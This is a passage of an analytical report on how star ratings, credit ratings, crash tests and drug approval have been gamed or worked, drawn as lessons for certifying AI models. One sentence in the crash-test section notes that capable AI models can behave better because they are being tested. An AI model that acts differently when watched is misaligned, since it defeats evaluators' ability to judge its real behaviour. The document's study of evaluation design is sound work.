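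Families did pay some attention. Han and colleagues cite an analysis by Werner and others, which found that one-star homes lost 8% of their market share after the ratings came out and five-star homes gained more than 6%. The stars thus affected homes modestly, through customers and the money they brought, and rewarded homes that exaggerated as well as homes that improved.

### Surgeons who could choose their patients

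A hospital can also improve its record without falsifying anything, by treating healthier people. Suppose a surgeon performs 100 heart bypass operations in a year and two patients die, a death rate of 2%. The next patient is very sick, with a 60% chance of dying without the operation and a 30% chance with it. The patient should clearly have the operation. But if the surgeon operates and the patient dies, the surgeon's death rate rises to nearly 3%, whereas if the surgeon refuses, it stays at 2%.

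The usual remedy is risk adjustment, a formula that allows for how ill each patient was beforehand. It protects surgeons only to the extent that it captures what they can see at the bedside. Bevan and Hood doubt that it can solve the problem, because deaths are so rare that one more changes a surgeon's annual result dramatically. Their evidence that English surgeons had become reluctant to take high-risk cases was anecdotal.

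New York and Pennsylvania provided a better test when they began publishing death rates for bypass surgery in the early 1990s. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used national records of older heart patients to compare these two states with the rest of the country. They followed everyone at risk of needing heart surgery, including people who never had an operation. If they had looked only at patients who had surgery, a hospital that turned away its sickest patients would have appeared to save more lives.

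The one benefit of the report cards was that patients and hospitals became better matched, which patients' choices may partly explain. But surgeons and hospitals also avoided severely ill patients to protect their reputations. On balance, spending rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

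### Averages that hide a dangerous weakness

CMS has also given American hospitals an overall rating of one to five stars since 2016. It sorts dozens of measures into five groups. Deaths, safety of care (mostly infections and complications), readmissions and patients' experience each normally count for 22% of the rating, and timely and effective care counts for the remaining 12%. Medicare's payments do not depend on the overall rating, so it can influence hospitals only through patients' choices and hospitals' concern for their reputation.

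With these weights, a hospital can make up for ten lost points on safety by scoring 2.8 points higher on everything else. The table shows three invented hospitals with scores out of 100, where four stars begin at 60 and five at 72. (The real calculation standardises the scores and sets its cut-offs with a statistical grouping method.)

| Hospital | Safety | Each of the other four groups | Weighted average | Stars from the average | With a four-star cap for poor safety | With one star deducted for poor safety |
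|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 20 | 87 | 72.3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Burley | 70 | 70 | 70.0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Corley | 20 | 75 | 62.9 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Ashby gets the top rating even though its patients are far more likely to catch an infection than Burley's. Its high scores for pleasant staff and prompt treatment offset its poor score for infections in the average, but they don't help a patient with an infected wound. Any index that averages an AI company's scores across several domains can hide a weakness in the same way.

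CMS changed the rule in late 2025. In the 2026 ratings, a hospital that ranks in the bottom quarter nationally for safety can have at most four stars. From 2027, every hospital in that quarter loses a star, unless it has only one. The cap affects Ashby but not Corley, which already had fewer than five stars. The deduction affects both, but Ashby still has the same rating as Burley.

A minimum standard for safety would be stricter, since no score elsewhere could make up for failing it. England's old star ratings came close to this for waiting times, because a trust that failed on them could end up with zero stars however well it did in other areas. But none of the nine key targets measured whether patients survived.

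## Credit ratings and the rules that depend on them

American nursing homes supplied much of the data behind their own star ratings. Companies that borrow by selling bonds usually go further and pay the agency that grades them. Laws and private contracts refer to those grades, so a bond's rating can determine who may own it and how much money the owner must hold in reserve in case the borrower fails to repay.

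### A long scale with one important line

Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade debt from AAA, for borrowers with an extremely strong capacity to repay, down to D, for those in default. The grades in between are AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C. Plus and minus signs divide most of them into three steps, called notches. Moody's, the other large agency, has an equivalent scale that begins at Aaa.

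Ratings from AAA to BBB− are "investment grade", and those from BB+ down are "speculative grade" or "junk". BBB− and BB+ are adjacent, so an analyst might well hesitate between them, but the legal difference can be large. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that some insurers, pension funds and money market funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt. For them, a scale of about 20 steps works as a pass/fail test, and a borrower that slips from BBB− to BB+ can no longer sell them its debt.

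Private users of ratings apply the same cutoff between investment grade and junk. Until July 2005, Lehman Brothers' bond index classed a bond as junk if either Moody's or S&P did. It then switched to the middle of the ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch. If Moody's and S&P put a bond just on opposite sides of the cutoff, it was junk under the old rule, but a BBB− from Fitch made it investment grade under the new one.

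In early 2008, S&P charged companies up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the amount borrowed for a rating, with a minimum of $67,500. At the top rate, a $500 million bond would have cost $212,500 to rate. Investors see the rating for free. The agencies used to charge investors instead, but investors could pass on the ratings they bought. The agencies switched to charging companies in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying was spreading.

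A borrower wants a high rating because it can then offer lower interest, while investors, who mostly want an accurate rating, pay the agency nothing. The agency's reputation restrains it, as in Pollrich and Wagner's model of a certifier that stays honest to protect its future fees. But agencies first rate many corporate bonds 10 or 20 years before the final repayment, so investors may take a long time to discover that a rating was too generous.

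### When a third agency grew

Legislators and investors have often called for more competition among agencies to improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this idea using the growth of Fitch, which issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in the industry group that includes airlines, shipping and pipelines. This variation let them check whether the older agencies' ratings changed more where Fitch grew faster.

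They found that ratings became more generous. When Fitch's share of the ratings in an industry was 14 percentage points higher, companies' ratings there averaged 0.19 notches higher, as if one company in five had moved up a notch, or one in nine after adjusting for each company's finances. Ratings also became worse at separating safe companies from risky ones. In one calculation, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

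Rating shopping is an unlikely cause, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the US, whether or not the borrower pays. A company can add a rating from Fitch but can't suppress the other two. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the older agencies' expected future profits, which gave them less reason to protect their reputations.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute Becker and Milbourn's finding. They also used Fitch's market share to measure competition, but found no relation between that share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had controlled for such differences too, so the disagreement is about whether their controls were sufficient. Whether competition inflated ordinary corporate ratings is unsettled. The evidence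 of inflation is stronger for securitised debt.

### AAA ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled loans and bonds into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold investors claims on the pool in slices. Losses fall on the bottom slice first, so the top slice is safer than the pool as a whole and can earn an AAA rating. Suppose a pool is worth $100 million and a rating agency's model indicates that losses will almost never exceed $40 million. The agency could then give AAA to a top slice of $60 million. The bank would like a larger AAA slice, because investors accept less interest on AAA debt.

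*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) using data from one of the three large rating agencies. On average, the share of a CDO rated AAA was 12.1 percentage points larger than the agency's own model implied. The gap was largest in the fifth of CDOs for which the model supported the smallest AAA share. In that group, the model supported an AAA rating for 42.6% of the pool, and the agency gave one to 69.4%.

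The agency later downgraded the CDOs its analysts had favoured more severely than the others. If the analysts had good reasons to depart from the model, such as a CDO manager's excellent record, those CDOs should have held up at least as well as the rest. Griffin and Tang calculate that the average AAA slice would have been rated BBB if the agency had kept to its model and its published default standards.

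In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang compared two teams within one agency, one that dealt with the banks and issued the first rating and another that monitored the CDO afterwards. Both teams used the same model on the same 355 CDOs, usually with little change in the assets. In its first report, which came within six months, the monitoring team judged the assets to be at least a notch worse in 37% of cases and at least a notch better in 10%. It also expected defaults to be more closely linked, so that many assets might fail together. The CDOs on which the teams differed most about this had more downgrades later. By the monitoring team's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had an AAA slice that failed the agency's own test, but the agency did not downgrade those slices at the time.

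Shopping for ratings could have inflated the published ones even if every agency had been honest. A bank that disliked an agency's rating could pay a small fee to end the contract, keep the rating secret and go to another agency. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tested this explanation against "catering", in which an agency relaxes its own standards to keep the business. If banks were only shopping among honest agencies, CDO slices rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than slices that could get an AAA from only one of the two. Among 2,790 CDOs, the slices with two AAAs did worse, although investors had accepted lower interest on them.

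Griffin and colleagues also had both agencies' detailed assumptions for 716 CDOs. When Moody's model supported 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P rated about 7% more debt AAA than its own model supported. When S&P's model supported 10% more, Moody's exceeded its own model by about 3.5%. These adjustments predicted later downgrades, but buyers had not demanded higher interest to compensate for them.

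Shopping and catering need different remedies. If borrowers had to disclose every rating they asked for, investors could see which borrowers had shopped. Disclosure would do little about catering, because the ratings themselves would be inflated.

### From six capital classes to twenty

A 2021 change in American insurance rules shows what can happen when a regulator replaces a coarse scale with a fine one. Life insurers own roughly 30% of US corporate bonds, and they must hold capital, meaning assets beyond what they owe policyholders, in case some of those bonds default. State regulators coordinate the rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The rules set a capital charge for each bond, a percentage of the bond's value that depends on its rating.

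The NAIC replaced its six classes with 20 at the end of 2021. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) both study the change. The table shows some of the charges they report.

| Rating | Old class | Old charge | New charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 1 | 0.39% | 0.16% |
| A− | 1 | 0.39% | 1.02% |
| BBB− | 2 | 1.26% | 2.17% |
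| BB+ | 3 | 4.46% | 3.15% |
| BB− | 3 | 4.46% | 6.02% |

The old scale rewarded insurers for buying the riskiest bonds in each class. Suppose an insurer has $100 million to invest, AAA bonds pay 4% a year and A− bonds pay 4.6%. Under the old rules, either choice required $390,000 of capital, so the A− bonds earned an extra $600,000 a year without requiring more capital. An earlier study by Bo Becker and Victoria Ivashina found that insurers favoured the higher-paying bonds within a class. Under the new rules, the AAA bonds require $160,000 of capital and the A− bonds $1,020,000. An insurer with capital to spare might still choose the A− bonds, but one close to its legal minimum has a reason to avoid them.

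The finer scale also made the investment-grade line less important. A fall from BBB− to BB+ used to add 3.2 percentage points to the capital charge and now adds about one. But the new scale also gave insurers a reason to want better ratings where they had been indifferent. Raising a bond's rating from A− to AAA used to save no capital and now cuts the charge by 84%.

### The move to private ratings

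An insurer can get a bond with a better rating by buying a safer bond or by finding a more generous rater. Private letter ratings made it easier to find a generous rater. The agency shows such a rating only to the borrower or a small group of investors, but under the NAIC's rules it counts the same as a public one. Most private ratings come from smaller agencies, chiefly Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), DBRS Morningstar and Egan-Jones. According to Gschossmann and colleagues, the share of life insurers' bonds with a private rating rose from about 5% at the end of 2020 to 10.4% at the end of 2024.

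To find out whether the new rules contributed, Gschossmann and colleagues took the bonds each insurer held at the end of 2020 and calculated how much its average charge would rise under the new scale. Insurers that had concentrated on the bottom of the old classes faced the largest increases, and they then moved further into privately rated bonds than other insurers did. An insurer whose charge was due to rise by 0.16 percentage points more than another's (one standard deviation) added about 0.77 percentage points more to its share of such bonds. This was a large response, given that the average insurer, counting small and large ones equally, had held only 1.57%. The response was several times stronger among insurers with relatively little spare capital.

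The private ratings appear to have been inflated. When a company had both kinds of bond outstanding in the same year, the privately rated one had a capital charge about 1.9 percentage points lower, even after Gschossmann and colleagues allowed for differences such as collateral and maturity. Yet the two bonds paid about the same interest, which suggests investors thought they were about equally risky.

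Based on the reported ratings, the insurers most affected by the reform seemed to have become safer. Their average charge, measured on the new scale throughout, fell by 11.5 basis points between 2020 and 2024. After correcting for inflated private ratings, Gschossmann and colleagues estimated a fall of about six basis points, roughly half as much. When they used less exposed insurers as a comparison group, correcting the ratings removed between 27% and 54% of the apparent improvement, depending on the correction, and the remaining improvement was no longer statistically significant.

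The experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of grades, because the NAIC also made the charges stricter overall. S&P Global had estimated that the new scale would raise the industry's total charge on bonds by 81%. Gschossmann and colleagues measure exposure by how much an insurer's charge was due to rise, so they cannot tell whether insurers were reacting to the finer steps or to the higher requirements. If the NAIC had kept six classes and only made the charges stricter, insurers might also have sought generous ratings, but only for bonds that a better rating would have moved into another class.

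The finer scale had some of the intended effect. Gschossmann and colleagues cite Florian Weinlich's finding that insurers became less inclined to pick the highest-paying publicly rated bonds in each class. The new incentive therefore worked better for bonds with public ratings.

### One notch or three

Drexler and Polacek, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, doubt that interest rates alone can show how inflated a rating is. They found that privately rated bonds paid 126 basis points more than public ones with the same rating, about the difference between an A− bond and a BBB− bond, which is three notches lower. But investors also demand more interest on bonds that are hard to sell, so a bond can pay more than its rating suggests even if the rating accurately forecasts default.

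To separate the two risks, they followed bonds that insurers bought between 2020 and 2024 and counted a bond as defaulted if its rating later fell to CC or below.

| | Privately rated | Publicly rated |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 0.88% (34 bonds) | 0.17% (53 bonds) |
| Speculative grade | 1.32% (30 bonds) | 1.65% (119 bonds) |
| All | 1.04% (64 bonds) | 0.46% (172 bonds) |

Among bonds with the same rating and similar features, the private ones were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default. Drexler and Polacek equate this with about one notch of rating inflation. In the safer half of their sample, which they describe as investment grade, the difference was 1.3 points, or about three notches. In the riskier half they found no inflation. All these estimates depend on few defaults, and the overall 0.5-point difference is significant only at the 10% level.

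They then looked at how far prices fell when insurers sold large amounts of a bond. Selling an entire issue would raise the yield on a privately rated bond by about 36 basis points more than on a publicly rated one. A general difference between the original and resale markets adds another 11, though this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, which brings the total for illiquidity to 47. One notch of extra default risk, from BBB to BBB−, adds about 57. Illiquidity and the extra default risk together account for roughly 104 of the 126 basis points, so treating the whole gap as hidden default risk would considerably overestimate the ratings inflation.

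This does not directly undermine the finding that rating inflation cancelled half of the reform's apparent benefit, because Gschossmann and colleagues based their correction on differences in capital charges, not in interest. They adjusted for collateral and other features of each bond but did not test whether the bonds later defaulted. The reform probably reduced risk by more than they estimate if private ratings are only about one notch too high, but it may have reduced risk by less if the three-notch figure is right for the safer bonds, which make up most of an insurer's portfolio.

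The two studies also differ on timing. Drexler and Polacek report that large insurers with the most to lose were already buying more privately rated bonds in 2018, after the NAIC announced its plans. In their figures, the effect peaked in 2021 and had disappeared by 2025. Gschossmann and colleagues found that the effect was still growing three years after the reform. Their data begin at the end of 2020, too late to show an early move, so some of the insurers they treat as not yet affected may already have reacted.

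The inflated private ratings do not seem to have fooled investors. Once Drexler and Polacek accounted for the interest a bond paid, knowing that its rating was private did not help predict default. The buyers of these bonds charged for the extra risk, whereas CDO buyers before 2008 had not noticed that ratings were inflated. The inflated ratings reduced only the capital that the rules required insurers to hold. That endangers policyholders, who rely on this capital and have no say in which bonds their insurer buys.

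Making investors pay for ratings would not necessarily help either. Drexler and Polacek describe private ratings as paid for by the investor, and earlier studies had found investor-paid ratings stricter than borrower-paid ones. But an insurer that needs less capital when its bonds have better ratings wants generous ratings as much as the borrower does. AI certification could have the same problem if a bank or hospital had to use a model with a certain safety grade. The customer, as well as the developer, would then have a reason to prefer a lenient certifier.

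### The agencies' reply and the regulator's new power

The insurers that faced the largest increases in capital charges bought the most additional privately rated bonds. Investors who use private ratings say they do so to keep sensitive business information confidential, and that the agencies' standards are rigorous. Confidentiality may well explain some of the demand, but it does not explain why purchases rose most among these insurers.

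In a June 2024 report, the NAIC warned that private ratings might be inflated. It had compared the agencies' ratings with its own assessments and found larger differences for the smaller agencies. It later withdrew the report amid disputes among the agencies. (Gschossmann and colleagues date the withdrawal to May 2025, while KBRA dates it to 2024.) Fitch used the data in its own report to argue that not all private ratings were the same.

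KBRA replied that the NAIC had looked at only 109 of the 8,152 privately rated securities that insurers held, and that Fitch was attacking smaller rivals to enter a growing market. Both are fair reasons for caution about those two reports. Neither objection applies to the later studies, which cover tens of thousands of bonds and were written by people who do not compete for rating business. However, those studies do not show that any particular agency inflated its ratings. Egan-Jones has faced the most specific questions. In July 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the company about its methods and staffing, citing reports that about 20 analysts had graded more than 3,000 private credit investments.

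Since 2022 the NAIC has required insurers to submit a report explaining each private rating, and it began to enforce this at the end of 2024. Without the report, an insurer may have to treat the bond as roughly a CCC, with a capital charge of 23.8%. Drexler and Polacek think this requirement may help explain why the effect they measured had faded by 2025.

Since 1 January 2026, state regulators and NAIC staff have also been able to challenge a rating that they do not consider a reasonable assessment of the risk. They can compare the bond with similar ones that other agencies have rated, carry out their own analysis, or check whether it pays more interest than other bonds with the same rating. The last check takes little work and should be informative, since investors seem to have recognised the inflation. But because hard-to-sell bonds also pay more, a regulator that relied on interest rates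 alone would challenge some accurate ratings.

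## Crash-test stars above a legal minimum for cars

Cars are the clearest working example of combining a legal minimum with grades. Unlike bond issuers, who usually pay for their own ratings, carmakers do not pay for the US government's crash-test stars, and they cannot stop the government from testing a car.

The US government's New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), run by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), awards cars one to five stars. So does Euro NCAP, whose sponsors include European governments, motor clubs and consumer groups. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor in each test.

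### A faster version of the legal test

American law sets a minimum standard for cars, but carmakers certify that their own cars meet it instead of getting approval in advance. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a report by congressional auditors, explains that NHTSA checks only a limited number of models, but a company whose car fails can face severe penalties, an expensive recall and lawsuits.

When NHTSA began rating cars in 1978, it ran the legal frontal crash test at 35 miles per hour instead of 30. The faster crash releases 36% more energy, which makes differences between cars easier to see. NHTSA buys the base model from an ordinary dealer, and a contractor tows it into a rigid wall with belted dummies in the front seats. Sensors record the forces on the dummies' heads and chests, and NHTSA converts them into a probability of serious injury. Each extra star means a lower probability. The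 programme's 2004 budget was only $7.7 million, yet about 85% of new vehicles sold had a crash rating, because a rating carries over until the model changes significantly.

The legal minimum later matched the rating test, when NHTSA began phasing in a legal frontal test at 35 miles per hour for cars built from September 2007. Most vehicles had until September 2014 to meet a new legal test of side collisions with a pole, but NHTSA added that test to the star ratings several years earlier to encourage carmakers to comply sooner.

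### How the American stars filled up

The table combines figures from NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) and the consumer group Public Citizen. NHTSA introduced stars in 1994, so the 1979 figure was converted to stars later.

| Model year | Tested vehicles with four or five stars for the driver in a frontal crash |
|---|---|
| 1979 | Under 30% |
| 2003 | 88% |
| 2007 | 98% |

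The higher ratings reflected real improvements, as cars had become better at protecting the dummy in the same crash. But the stars no longer gave buyers much information, and GAO warned in 2005 that they provided little incentive for carmakers to improve further. They also missed serious weaknesses. IIHS had begun hitting cars from the side with a barrier as high as the front of an SUV, and gave 27 vehicles its lowest rating, mainly because they had no side airbags. NHTSA had given 21 of those vehicles four or five stars for side crashes. Its test used a lower barrier, and its side rating did not count head injuries.

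NHTSA made its tests harder for model year 2011, with new dummies, the pole test and an overall score. By 2022, almost all vehicles again had four or five stars, according to Consumer Reports (2022). NHTSA has made no major upgrade since. In late 2024 it decided to add a pedestrian protection test and four more driver-assistance technologies from model year 2026. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) postponed both changes by a year after the carmakers' association asked for more time. A proposal from August 2026, summarised in PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), would delay the new overall ratings by another two years.

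The carmakers also objected to NHTSA's plan to use pass/fail results for the additions. For driver-assistance systems, NHTSA's website shows a checkmark if the system passes and nothing if it doesn't. The association argued that buyers could not tell a strong pass from a bare one, and that carmakers would have little incentive to make small improvements. NHTSA agreed that graded ratings would be useful, but pointed out that checkmarks had worked before. About 6% of vehicles had a forward collision warning that met NHTSA's requirements in 2011, and 92% did by 2023. A pass mark may well help spread a technology that few cars have, although these figures cannot show how many carmakers would have added the warning anyway.

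### Europe's published timetable

Euro NCAP revises its tests every three years and keeps them fixed in between. Under its *Application of Star Rating* (2025), a rating is valid for the three-year period in which the car earned it and the two periods after that, so it lasts nine years at most. EU energy labels have no fixed schedule for rescaling.

The latest rules took effect in 2026. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) divides the assessment into four stages, each worth 100 points. Safe Driving covers features such as seatbelt reminders and driver monitoring, and Crash Avoidance covers automatic braking and lane-keeping. Crash Protection contains the traditional crash tests. Post-Crash Safety covers how quickly rescuers can find the car and get people out. The cut-offs for Safe Driving rise in 2027 and again in 2028, while those for Crash Avoidance rise only in 2027. The table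 applies the cut-offs to an invented car.

| Stage | Car's score | Needed for five stars in 2026 | In 2027 | In 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | 62 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Crash Avoidance | 72 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Crash Protection | 82 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Post-Crash Safety | 85 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| **Stars awarded** | | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Each lower star requires ten fewer points in every stage. In 2028, the car's 62 for Safe Driving is enough for only three stars, however well it scores in the other stages. Euro NCAP calls this the worst score principle. A car can use a surplus from a neighbouring stage to make up a shortfall of at most five points. Ashby, the invented hospital which had a high average despite a safety score of 20, would get no stars under this rule.

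Carmakers know the 2028 cut-offs two years ahead and can design for them. The first two cars tested under the new rules, a BMW and a Zeekr, both earned five stars, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*. Two cars are too few to show whether the cut-offs are demanding enough.

### The side of the car that nobody tested

In 1995 IIHS introduced a frontal test in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. At first, fewer than 20% of the vehicles it tested earned a good rating, but by 2012 virtually all did, according to an IIHS report quoted in Collision Repair's *Small Overlap, Big Difference*. Drivers of these highly rated cars were still dying in frontal crashes. About a quarter of the crashes that killed or seriously injured them involved only the front corner of the car, as when it clips a tree. Such a crash largely misses the car's main energy-absorbing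 structure.

IIHS therefore added a "small overlap" test in 2012, in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Insurance Journal (2012) reported the first results, for 11 luxury and near-luxury cars. Two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. The poor ones were a Mercedes, an Audi and two Lexus models.

Carmakers responded quickly. By mid-2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). But IIHS had only been testing the driver's side. When it ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, only one would have earned a good rating. Three would have been acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches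 farther into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's.

Some differences between the driver's and passenger's sides were small enough to be due to chance, and the steering column and pedals need bracing that also protects the driver. But the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visibly different structures on the left and right. Two other SUVs looked symmetrical but did much worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used thicker or stronger metal only on the driver's side.

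IIHS also tried the older 40% overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both would have earned a good rating. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the same side, so carmakers had a reason to strengthen it, but no other organisation ran the small overlap test.

Drivers really were safer, and every car on the road has a driver, so this was not quite gaming. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to begin with the driver's side if that let them improve more cars quickly. It started rating the passenger's side in 2017. FenderBender's *Crash Tests Reveal Range of Problems for Midsize SUVs* describes serious deficiencies in some 2018 models, but by 2023 virtually every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides. An AI evaluator could run a similar check by repeating a published safety test with a change the developer had not prepared for, such as putting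 the dangerous requests in another language.

### Deaths in real crashes

Crash ratings predict a driver's risk of dying in a frontal crash. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) calculated the share of drivers in frontal crashes who died, for each small overlap rating. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated cars, and drivers of acceptable-rated cars were 11% less likely. The 5% difference for marginal-rated cars was not statistically significant.

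The 12% figure probably understates the benefit in the crashes the test imitates. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that federal records do not identify small overlap crashes, so the study had to include all frontal ones. If a quarter of the deaths in poor-rated cars happened in small overlap crashes, and a better design helped only in those, a 12% fall in deaths overall would mean that deaths in small overlap crashes fell by nearly half. But the study did not control for model year, so other improvements in newer cars may explain part of the difference.

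The gap was larger for the older 40% test. A bulletin from HLDI, a research institute affiliated with IIHS, cites an analysis of 14 years of crashes. In a frontal crash, the analysis found, drivers of good-rated cars were 46% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones, and drivers of cars in the two middle grades were 33% less likely.

Cars with the same top grade can also differ in ways that matter for safety. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests and real-world driver death risk* found that the measurements behind the side ratings predicted drivers' deaths, even though at least three-quarters of the vehicles were within the range for a good rating on most of them. IIHS has since made the side test harder. Only one of seven midsize cars earned a good rating in IIHS's *Few midsize cars excel in updated side crash test* (2022).

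These studies compare cars with different ratings, so on their own they do not prove that the ratings made cars safer. The lopsided SUVs provide much of the missing evidence, because the companies had strengthened the side that IIHS tested and often neglected the other. That pattern would be unlikely if they had been responding to something other than the rating.

### Why the stars are hard to fake

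Carmakers have little control over crash tests, whereas American nursing homes supplied their own health statistics. NHTSA tests a car that any customer could have bought, so a company can't send it a specially reinforced one. Being in a laboratory also doesn't make a car's steel stronger, but the most capable AI models can increasingly behave better because they are being tested. Manufacturers have more control over the checkmarks for driver-assistance systems, which NHTSA awards when the manufacturer attests that the system passes.

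The testers have little reason to be generous. Taxes fund NHTSA's ratings, and the insurers behind IIHS have to pay for injuries if a rating is wrong. A carmaker can advertise its most flattering rating but can't suppress the others, so several testers helped expose weaknesses. Competition among credit-rating agencies was riskier because the borrowers they rated were their customers.

Car buyers have a reason to care about safety ratings because they and their families will be in the car. In a study for IIHS, *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, Cicchino (2012) questioned American dealers after the Volvo S60 did well in the first small overlap tests. Half reported more interest in the car. Sales of the S60 rose by 41% from the week before the announcement to the week after, but the week before had been unusually slow. Compared with the week before that,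 the increase was 16%. Sales of all Volvos fell by 10% over the same period, so the rating probably helped, although weekly sales vary a lot.

### People outside the car

A pedestrian has no say in which car a driver buys, and the American ratings left out pedestrians for decades. By 2005, the European, Australian and Japanese programmes all had pedestrian tests. NHTSA's first crash test for pedestrian protection is due to begin with model year 2027, almost 50 years after it started rating cars.

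The ratings may even have made large vehicles more dangerous to others. Experts told GAO that manufacturers had made the fronts of large vehicles stiffer to get better scores, because a heavy vehicle has more energy to absorb when it hits a test wall. A stiffer front protects the people inside but can make a collision worse for those in a smaller car. GAO cites a 2003 NHTSA study of frontal collisions between cars and light trucks or vans, which found almost four times as many deaths in the cars. The trucks' greater weight and height also contributed to this difference. The frontal star ratings do not measure this danger, because they only compare vehicles of similar weight.

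In 2005, Euro NCAP rated pedestrian protection separately from the safety of people inside the car, so buyers could ignore it. Since 2009, the overall star rating has included pedestrian protection, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. A carmaker that wants five stars now has to protect pedestrians too. An AI grading scheme could similarly withhold its top grade from a model that keeps its customers' data safe but helps criminals attack other people.

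The pressure on carmakers to protect pedestrians and cyclists is still limited. Protecting them in a collision is worth 20 of the 100 points for Crash Protection, and a car that scores fewer than ten of those also loses the 20 points available for avoiding pedestrians and cyclists ahead of it. A car that scored zero for protecting them could in principle still get four stars if it earned at least 70 of the remaining 80 points in each of Crash Protection and Crash Avoidance and did well enough in the other two stages.

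## Yes-or-no approval of medicines and aircraft

A company with a new medicine or airliner has to wait for an agency to approve it before selling it, whereas American carmakers certify their own cars and can sell them without waiting for the government. People who want to license frontier AI usually have drug and aircraft approval in mind. Both systems have kept dangerous products from the public but have also let some through, and drug approval has sometimes kept good medicines from people who needed them.

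### How a veto produces evidence

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. After testing it on animals, the company registers it with the FDA and begins trials in people. Phase I trials look for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II trials give the drug to a fairly small group of patients, and phase III trials give it to many more. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that human trials typically last five to ten years and that about 90% of the drugs that enter them are never approved. The final application can run to 100,000 pages. The FDA approves about 60% of applications, and each approval covers particular diseases and doses and requires particular warnings.

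Few companies would do all this voluntarily. Suppose a company thinks its drug has a 60% chance of working and could earn $600 million by selling it untested. A trial would cost $150 million. A drug that passed would earn $900 million, and one that failed would earn nothing. Testing is worth 0.6 × 900 − 150 = $390 million on average, so the company would rather skip it. If the law bans untested drugs, the choice is between $390 million and nothing, and the company runs the trial. An "untested" label would have the same effect only if it put off enough buyers to reduce earnings from the untested drug below $390 million.

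The veto can also keep a useful drug off the market. If the trial cost $550 million, the company would lose $10 million on average by testing, so it would abandon a drug that would probably have worked. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the required experiments, not from the agency's decision.

Companies are less diligent once they have approval. The FDA often asks for further studies after a drug goes on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments and had submitted another eight for review. The FDA can still order a drug off the market, but that is a much bigger step than withholding approval.

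### The two errors

A drug regulator can approve a harmful drug or hold back a beneficial one. Withdrawals give a rough idea of how often regulators make the first mistake. According to *How safe are new drugs?*, 4.2% of the new drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 were later withdrawn. An earlier American study found a rate of 2.9% in the United States, or 16 of 548 drugs. These percentages understate the problem because regulators often respond to a newly discovered danger by adding a warning to the label instead of withdrawing the drug.

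Nobody can count the victims of delay so directly, but one estimate comes from cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on incomplete evidence. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites a study which found that early access had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. The patients would have lost that time if the FDA had waited for the usual proof.

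### Approvals just before a deadline

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA took too long to review drugs. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, on condition that it met deadlines for 90% of applications. It had six months for the most important new drugs and 12 months for the rest, a limit that fell to ten months in 1997. Missing too many deadlines put the fee income at risk. But a decision a week late counted the same as one six months late, so the agency lost this reason to hurry once a deadline had passed.

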